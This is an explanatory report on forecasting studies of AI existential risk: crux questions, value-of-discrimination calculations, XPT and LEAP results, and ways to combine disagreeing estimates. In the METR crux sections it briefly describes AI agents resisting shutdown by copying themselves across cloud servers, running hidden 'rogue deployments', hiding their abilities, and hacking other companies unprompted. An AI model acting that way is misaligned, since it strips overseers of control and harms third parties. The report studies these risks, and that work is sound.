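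Capability milestones also did badly, including whether AI would write at least five published review articles and five of Apple's top ten apps. Both groups already expected very capable AI by 2100, so early signs of it would not much surprise them. For example, the concerned group gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and the skeptics gave 70%. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI reached that milestone.

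With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, allowing repeats. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. The superforecaster question ranked above each competing question in about 75% of the skeptics' samples, but the order of most of the skeptics' other questions was largely due to chance.

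### Why the METR question brings people together

VOI concerns one person. To find questions that would reduce a disagreement, FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares how far apart two people are today with how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer:

Disagreement between a and b = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = disagreement today − [P(yes) × disagreement after yes + P(no) × disagreement after no]

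A question with a positive VOD is a converging crux, meaning the two people should end up closer together, and one with a negative VOD is a diverging crux. Dividing VOD by today's disagreement gives the percentage of the gap the question should close.

The two people usually disagree about P(yes) as well, so FRI uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. In one FRI example, Alice gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Their odds are 99 and 1/99, so the compromise is even odds, or 50%. Alice puts the risk of disaster at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without, for an overall risk of 1%. Their disagreement is 1.28 today, and would be 0 if AGI arrives and about 1.5 if it doesn't. VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the disagreement today.

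Nothing in the real study came close to that. The question about METR had the highest median VOD across the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. These are the forecasts of the median pair, whom FRI calls Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
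| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise chance of a yes is 22.17%. On FRI's measure, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%, which reduces the 22.7-point gap to the report's figure of 21.48 points. Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. By either calculation, the best question in the study would close only about one point of the gap.

Blake hardly moves, and a yes would push the pair further apart. They are still expected to converge because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than Blake does, so by the compromise estimate Yael is likely to get reassuring news. A question can be a converging crux only if the two already disagree about the chance of a yes. If they agreed on that chance, each person's forecasts would average back to today's number, and they could not expect the gap to shrink.

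The question appeals to both sides for different reasons. A yes would give skeptics the kind of demonstration they wanted to see, and would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1%. A no would lower the concerned participants' median from 25% to about 23%, because they were confident enough in their theories of how AI might become dangerous that years of progress without these abilities should make them worry less.

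The METR question, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, was the best converging crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next most common, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without asking, was best for only seven. But the METR question made no difference to many pairs and would widen the disagreement in a few.

### Cruxes that push people apart

The strongest diverging crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. In the median pair, Riley puts the risk at 30% and Claire puts it at 0.0000001%. Riley sees a 20% chance that at least three of the researchers will halve their estimates. Riley would lower the forecast to 15% if that happened and raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire sees a 1% chance of it happening and would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

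The compromise chance of a yes is about 5%, so Riley will most likely not get some hoped-for good news and will become more worried. The expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

The same thing happens with AI policy. The concerned group gave a 65% chance that the US would adopt at least four of 12 policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, compared with the skeptics' 15%. Concerned participants would find adoption reassuring, so if the skeptics are right that it won't happen, the gap between the two groups' views of AI risk should grow.

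A diverging crux is still worth asking about, because it can show that two people trust different authorities. But an organizer who promises that "we'll know more by 2030" should check whether knowing more will bring the participants closer to agreement.

### How the method can go wrong

The METR question shows how hard it is to write a crux that means the same thing to everyone. One condition for a yes is that AI can resist being shut down "in the wild". A reader of FRI's summary asked whether it would be enough for an AI to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies survive when someone deletes one, or whether it would have to break into secure private computers, which is much harder. Among the participants, one skeptic thought an AI might pass "only barely", and two suspected that safety organizations would have a motive to announce a yes.

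Even people who agree on the wording may picture different events. A concerned participant, called Ume by FRI, would go from 60% to 3% after a yes on the METR question, though most people would become more worried. Ume thought that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass would probably hide its abilities, so an AI that displayed them was probably safe. If METR found these abilities in an AI that was plainly trying to escape, Ume might react quite differently. An organizer can find such differences by asking people to describe what they imagine happening if the answer is yes.

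A forecast that assumes an event happens can reflect what the event reveals as well as what it causes, as with forecasts of deaths under a mask mandate. Someone could sensibly support new AI regulation and still raise their forecast of AI risk when it passes, because it might be a sign that AI had frightened the government into acting. FRI thinks most participants answered this way. Such answers are suitable for finding out what would change participants' minds, but not for choosing a policy.

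People may also be wrong about how they would react, and FRI's participants did seem to underestimate how much policy news affected them. Researchers can't check most conditional forecasts, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a way around this that FRI is using to test AI forecasters. In the strategy game *Freeciv*, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens in both cases. This measures how well a forecaster predicts the consequences of an event, but to learn whether people predict their own reactions well, organizers will have to ask them again after the event.

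### Conditional trees

FRI also tested a way to get better questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews, approximately, with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for an event by about 2030 that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that number. Next, the interviewer asked the person to suppose the event had happened and name a later one, often for 2050 and then 2070. This produces a chain of warning signs, each with its own updated forecast.

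The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these forecasts and other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of those questions. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best question overall, which scored 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and people would fail to respond effectively. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

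The top question for 2030, for both the superforecasters and a separate group of concerned experts, was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms from many people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. Such agreement is rare in this debate.

Popular questions are a weak baseline, since people choose them for interest and not for what they reveal about extinction. Some of the interview questions also reached the final comparison because the same eight superforecasters had already rated them highly. All eight were skeptics from FRI's 2023 study, and with so few raters, one enthusiastic rating could raise an average considerably. The result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter, but weaker evidence that the interviews are worth their considerable cost. A fairer test would compare the interview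 questions with the best questions experts could write down without being interviewed.

McCaslin and colleagues also tried to address a weakness of the 2023 study, which had examined only one event at a time. They asked the superforecasters for a forecast under each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four leading questions. This can show whether two warning signs together are more alarming than their separate effects suggest, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question.

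A tree can also show two people which step in a chain of events they disagree about. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking the other person's chain and filling in one's own probabilities.

### Where the leading cruxes stand in late 2026

One of FRI's 2030 questions was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or one of several other famous problems in mathematics, and AI did so in 2026. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. Both groups had said that it would barely affect their forecasts of catastrophe. FRI could now ask the same 22 people whether their forecasts changed, which would be an easy way to test how well they predict their own reactions.

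Another question was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, so the answer looks likely to be yes well before 2030.

One of the skeptics' better cruxes, whether developers have tried to "disable or destroy" an expensive AI system after it sought power, is harder to judge. FRI counted hacking on an AI's own initiative as seeking power. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, reports that recent AI systems have hacked other companies, and METR's president discussed one such incident before the US Senate (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In a case that Rein cites, the developer stopped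 the run within hours, but it is unclear from FRI's wording whether stopping one run counts as disabling the system.

METR's own question is still open, but the evidence has moved towards a yes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. But METR concluded, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. In October, Rein wrote that AI systems still seemed fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour.

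These findings fall short of a yes, mainly because an AI that can't hide from investigators will struggle to avoid being shut down. They also describe agents from early 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since. With four years left, the skeptics' 1% chance of a yes looks too low. If the median skeptic now gave it 25%, as the concerned group did in 2023, and kept the same conditional forecasts, the averaging rule would raise their forecast of catastrophe:

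0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1% ≈ 0.33%

That is more than three times their original 0.1%, but still far below the concerned group's 20%.

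## Checking the forecasts against events and later panels

In both the XPT and the 2023 study, the two sides still disagreed after debating. Events could still narrow the disagreement by showing whose forecasts were better or by giving everyone the same new evidence. FRI has now scored the first XPT questions to resolve, and since 2025 it has been asking a new panel related questions.

### The first 38 answers

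By mid-2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, clean energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on four measures:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
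| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were closer, though neither group did well. When each group's four probabilities are multiplied together, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the four results were independent. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who was right about that would have done well on all of them. If the four count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3.

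The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

FRI compared the superforecasters with a different group of specialists in each field. Both groups of specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

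Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as an XPT participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The group medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Someone who gives such an event a 3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0009, while the no-change rule gets a perfect zero. The no-change rule would also score perfectly on human extinction every year until extinction happened, so its success on these questions is no reason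 to trust it about 2100.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI also checked whether more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-run risks for 2100. The researchers sorted them into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

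The scores therefore give no reason to prefer either side's view of extinction. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to the subject, because the test could have missed a real connection.

One limit is the small number of participants. If all 169 had usable scores, a true correlation of about 0.21 would have reached statistical significance four times out of five. Among the 30 or so AI specialists, the correlation would have needed to be about 0.49 to reach significance as often, which would be unusually strong.

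Luck makes the test weaker still. A score on 38 questions, some of them probably parts of the same question, reflects chance as well as skill. Leaving aside any noise in the risk forecasts themselves:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.2. FRI would then have had a fair chance of missing that correlation even with all 169 people.

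More people and more questions would reduce both problems, but they wouldn't fix a third, which is that most of the questions had little to do with whether AI will kill people. Two participants who agree about everything up to 2025 but disagree about the 2050s will get the same score, whichever of them is right.

FRI could check whether accuracy on only the AI questions correlates with forecasts of AI risk. That comparison might favour the worried participants, since the experts did better on those questions and were more worried. But it would mostly show who had expected language models to improve quickly, and someone who was right about that could still be wrong about the danger.

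### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligent AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would count heavily against the superforecasters, because the experts thought it nine times as likely, but a no would hardly count against the experts, who gave it a 91% chance compared with the superforecasters' 99%.

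FRI will also be able to score forecasts of when the first advanced AI system appears, how much the US spends on computing research, how many people in developed countries are in the labour force, and how much of the US economy consists of software and information services. The economic questions may be especially useful because they bear on whether capable AI quickly changes the rest of the world, one of the main disputes in the 2023 study.

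Other questions cover global temperatures, solar and wind power, carbon capture, green hydrogen, nuclear attacks and international health emergencies. Both groups expected about two health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less informative. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.35% and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%, so the absence of one would barely help show which group was more accurate. FRI hopes to learn more from the other questions by checking whether people who forecast well over five to eight years and people who forecast badly have different views about extinction.

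### A new panel without the debate

When FRI launched LEAP in June 2025, it dropped the XPT's teams and discussion because debate had not generally resolved disagreements there. Panelists complete a survey of five or six questions roughly once a month, and FRI plans to run the surveys for at least three years. Panelists answer nearly every question, so their scores are easier to compare than those of XPT participants, who could choose many of their questions. FRI pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000 for completing the surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

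The first three surveys drew 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Murphy and colleagues found most of the experts through lists of highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated papers, economists who study technology, and staff of AI companies and think tanks. Recruiting from lists represents a field better than advertising for volunteers, but only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists took part. About 28% of those who responded to the first survey had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI originally set out to represent.

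The researchers corrected for this by giving some people's answers more weight than others'. If they had corrected only for ties to effective altruism, each person with such ties would have counted as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. The weighting barely changed the results. But the first three surveys covered AI's progress and uses, not extinction, where ties to effective altruism might matter more. Weighting also can't correct for traits that FRI didn't measure, such as how much people like forecasting.

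Even in these early surveys, experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, and found no statistically significant difference on 69% of them. The superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But the superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

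### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

Most of LEAP's questions have not yet resolved, but several early forecasts already look too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, by the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90% by then. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

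AI also improved at programming faster than experts had predicted. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each extra problem adds almost seven points, and the problems change over time, so a single score is not very precise. Still, Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

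The forecasts missed most badly on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous maths problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that AI had found. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd also cites, the median date for this kind of achievement was about 2054.

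The official result may be different. FRI will count a solution only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found it or that people found it with substantial help from AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, though it could report a solution sooner. If the institute hasn't reported one by the end of 2027, FRI must record a no for that date. Someone who forecast 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81 (lower is better).

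Many experts with low forecasts said the two-year wait made the earlier dates almost impossible. The 10% therefore partly reflects their view of the Clay Institute's procedures, and they may have thought an AI solution itself was more likely than that. FRI could avoid this by asking separately when AI will produce a solution and when the institute will recognize it.

### Who came closest

Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

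The comparison also covered revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

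Todd's own forecasts were also too low, including a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Todd blames this partly on uncertainty about whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue, which led to forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. The other mistake was thinking in percentage points. On an exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so gains that look small can come just before very large ones.

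This fits the XPT result that people did not beat a simple trend. But advice to follow the trend is easier to give in hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2025 had to decide which trend to follow.

Todd's ranking agrees with the XPT scores on AI, which makes it more believable. It is weaker evidence of who forecasts well in general, because Todd selected the measures and several test maths and programming, where AI has improved especially fast. Company leaders also make many vague statements, so how accurate they seem depends on which statements the reader picks and how generously the reader interprets them.

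Most of the same forecasters were right not to expect AI to have large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. This matters for the dispute about risk because the skeptics in the 2023 study had expected AI to become very capable but to spread slowly through the economy. Fast progress on benchmarks does not refute that view, though the growth in revenue suggests that AI is also spreading faster than many people expected.

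### Nine months of changing forecasts

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from LEAP's first survey. It concerned how much AI will have affected human society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these averages for people who answered both times:

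| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters raised their estimates slightly past the point where the LEAP experts had started. The experts raised theirs too, so a difference remained, but it fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In the XPT, by contrast, the superforecasters' forecast of AI extinction had moved away from the experts'.

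Both increases are probably real, but the narrowing may be due to chance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest changed it by one level or less. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels, and with at most 60 superforecasters, a difference of 0.19 levels between the two groups' increases could easily arise by chance.

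The LEAP panelists had no organized debate, so arguments between teams can't explain the increases. News about AI is the obvious explanation, but some superforecasters may also have seen the experts' higher estimates in the survey results FRI publishes and adjusted towards them. FRI could test this by showing a random half of the panel the other group's answers before asking the question again.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. For the end of 2026, the superforecasters predicted a length of 3.5 hours and the experts 3.4. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos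 model before the survey closed.

### Have the groups drawn closer on danger?

In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

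These forecasts are high, but they don't show that superforecasters now share the fear of extinction. An AI catastrophe in the XPT meant more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the new survey's threshold of 50. A software error in a power grid or a badly planned cyberattack could reach the lower threshold, and forecasters most often expected causes like these. A superforecaster could have given the smaller event a 70% chance in 2022 and still put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

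FRI also asked about a catastrophe on the XPT's scale, under two of LEAP's scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. These were the experts' medians:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The text of FRI's summary gives these medians only for experts. Without the superforecasters' answers to the same question, nobody can tell whether the gap between the two groups on AI catastrophe has closed since 2022.

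The forecasts that can be set side by side are these:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, asked in 2022 | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI, asked in 2026 | 2047 | 2050 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, asked in 2022 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, asked in 2026 | — | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |

The groups' dates seem to have gone from 14 years apart to three, with the order reversed, but the two surveys appear to have measured different things. The experts' date moved later over four years in which AI improved faster than experts had expected, which would be a strange response to the evidence.

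In 2022 FRI defined AGI by its long list of abilities, but in 2026 AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a professional who was better than 90% of their peers, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the professional. Panelists predicted when most of LEAP would agree that such a system existed, assuming this happened before 2100.

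The last condition, that the panel agrees by 2100, makes these dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it would agree by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which falls around 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, so their unconditional date would also be later than 2047.

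The panels also had different members. The XPT's AI experts were about 30 volunteers, while LEAP's are a much larger group that includes economists and policy specialists. This could explain why the newer experts' forecast of catastrophe is below 12% even if progress is rapid. If their overall forecast were 5% and the superforecasters had stayed at 2.13%, the gap would have shrunk from about 10 percentage points to 3 without anybody changing their mind.

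Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into one number also requires a probability for each scenario. FRI has no direct estimate of these probabilities, because its 2025 question asked panelists to predict a vote.

On the evidence so far, events have probably done more than argument to change superforecasters' expectations of how important AI will be. There is no comparable evidence about their expectations of danger, which may not have changed with them. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe was the same whether or not AI learned to write long programs without bugs. Skeptics who reason this way can accept every recent surprise about AI's abilities and still be just as doubtful that it will cause deaths on a large scale.

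The best way to find out would be for FRI to ask as many of the XPT's 169 participants as possible the original questions again, with the same definitions and no new conditions, and compare each person's answers with their own from 2022. The spring 2026 surveys came before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution, so the same panelists' next answers should show whether that result changed their forecasts of risk as well as of progress.

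## Using the numbers when the groups still disagree

Until FRI repeats its original questions, anyone who needs a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 has two XPT estimates to work with. The median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They can believe one group, believe neither, combine the estimates or report both.

### Whom to believe

The superforecasters' probabilities on earlier questions roughly matched how often things happened, and fewer superforecasters than experts came to the XPT already worried about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would prefer to use neither group's numbers. But if they had to choose, they would use the superforecasters', because past research found that experts forecast worse than people trained to combine information and correct for bias.

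But that record comes from ordinary times. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez and Harris that if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, it may make sense to defer to them. The experts have also forecast AI progress since 2022 more accurately than the superforecasters, though both groups' forecasts were too low. Rodriguez had expected to trust the superforecasters, but wanted to give the experts more weight after seeing the results. Rodriguez was suspicious of this reaction because the superforecasters' estimates were lower than Rodriguez's own. It is right to be suspicious here, because people who simply pick the group that agrees with them learn nothing from the tournament.

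Narayanan and Kapoor argue for using neither group's estimate, because nobody can justify such a number to a sceptic. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can count small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so they call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

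They also argue that a good track record can't show who is right about tiny probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

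Those figures assume the two answer different questions, of which only 1% are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, a rough calculation suggests about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Tests on known risks such as lightning could therefore show who exaggerates small probabilities, but not whether skill at judging them carries over to an event with no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on this second point.

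Karger agrees that both groups may be wrong and warns against assuming that the truth lies between them. One reason for doubt is how far the public's forecasts fell when FRI changed the answer format and added examples of rare events. When FRI later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number.

However, ignoring every estimate isn't neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if forecasts are this unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either.

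### Combining the two medians

The simplest way to get one figure is the plain average:

(3% + 0.38%) / 2 = 1.69%

Another way to combine the two forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.0309, and 0.38% to odds of 0.00381. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives 0.01086, which converts back to a probability of 1.07%.

The choice hardly matters for probabilities near the middle of the scale, but it can matter enormously for small ones:

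| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 3% | 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 3% | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 0.018% |

The plain average can't fall below half of the higher forecast, so the more worried group largely determines it. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. One absurdly low forecast can lower it sharply, and a forecast of 0% makes it zero.

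The plain average suits someone who thinks one of the groups is right and that each is equally likely to be. Someone who trusts one group more can change the weights. With 90% on the superforecasters, they would get 0.64%, which is still well above the superforecasters' figure. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are making rough estimates from much the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

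In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in AI forecasts, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted a reasonable argument for simple averages. The simple average seems better for the XPT because the two groups have different views of how the world works, so their forecasts don't look like random errors around the same answer.

A third option is to put everyone's forecasts in one list and take the median. With 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the median would fall between 0.38% and 1%, mostly because FRI recruited three times as many superforecasters as AI experts.

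Any single figure, such as "about 1%", also hides the disagreement within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, so they were less worried than the median superforecaster. Another quarter gave 12% or more.

### Reporting both figures

Karger wants people in policy debates to use the two medians as reference points, so that they can say whether they are more or less worried than each group, and why. Economists already do something similar with inflation, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked their expectations since the 1960s.

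Without reference points, people can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%, five times the AI experts' median.

A short report of the XPT's result could read:

> In forecasts that closed in October 2022, the median forecast among 29 AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among 88 superforecasters was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

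It should also give each side's main reasons. If a low forecast depends on robots staying clumsy, for example, readers will know to trust it less when robots improve.

Rodriguez objected that people sometimes have to choose a number, because they need one for a calculation and won't work out their own. Karger suggested doing the calculation with each group's figure. If the conclusion is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that purpose. If it changes, the analyst should say so and be less confident.

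This is more work for the reader, but there is some evidence that officials want more than a number. Karger described research by Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz on why US intelligence agencies did not build crowd forecasts into their reports, even though the forecasts were accurate. Bureaucracy and weak incentives were part of the reason, but decision-makers also wanted explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor think they should want them, because a government that restricts people has to justify this to the public, and it can't do that with a number nobody can explain.

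### When the gap changes the decision

A policy is worth its cost, on a simple calculation, if the cost is lower than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

Expected benefit = forecast × share of the risk removed × loss

If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI would then have an expected benefit of about $3 trillion if the risk is 0.38%, and $24 trillion if it is 3%.

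| Cost of the policy | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | No | Yes |
| $50 trillion | No | No |

The disagreement matters only for the $10 trillion policy, which is worth its cost if the risk is above 1.25%. Even the method of pooling changes that decision, because the plain average of 1.69% is above the threshold and the geometric mean of 1.07% is below it.

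Some governments might prefer to set a limit on the risk. If the limit were a chance of AI catastrophe below 5% by 2100, the risk would already be low enough under the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13%, but would have to fall by more than half under the experts' estimate of 12%.

Several skeptics in FRI's 2023 study thought their own low forecasts were high enough to justify action. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one saying "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance. That is right for policies with small downsides, but it can't be right for all policies, because the same policy would prevent 25 times as much expected harm if the chance were 25% rather than 1%.

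People can also agree on the forecast and disagree about what to do. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, points out that when people dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Organizers could ask participants which they believe. Conversely, Karger suspects that the two groups might agree on many policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm, even if their risk estimates differ by a factor of ten.

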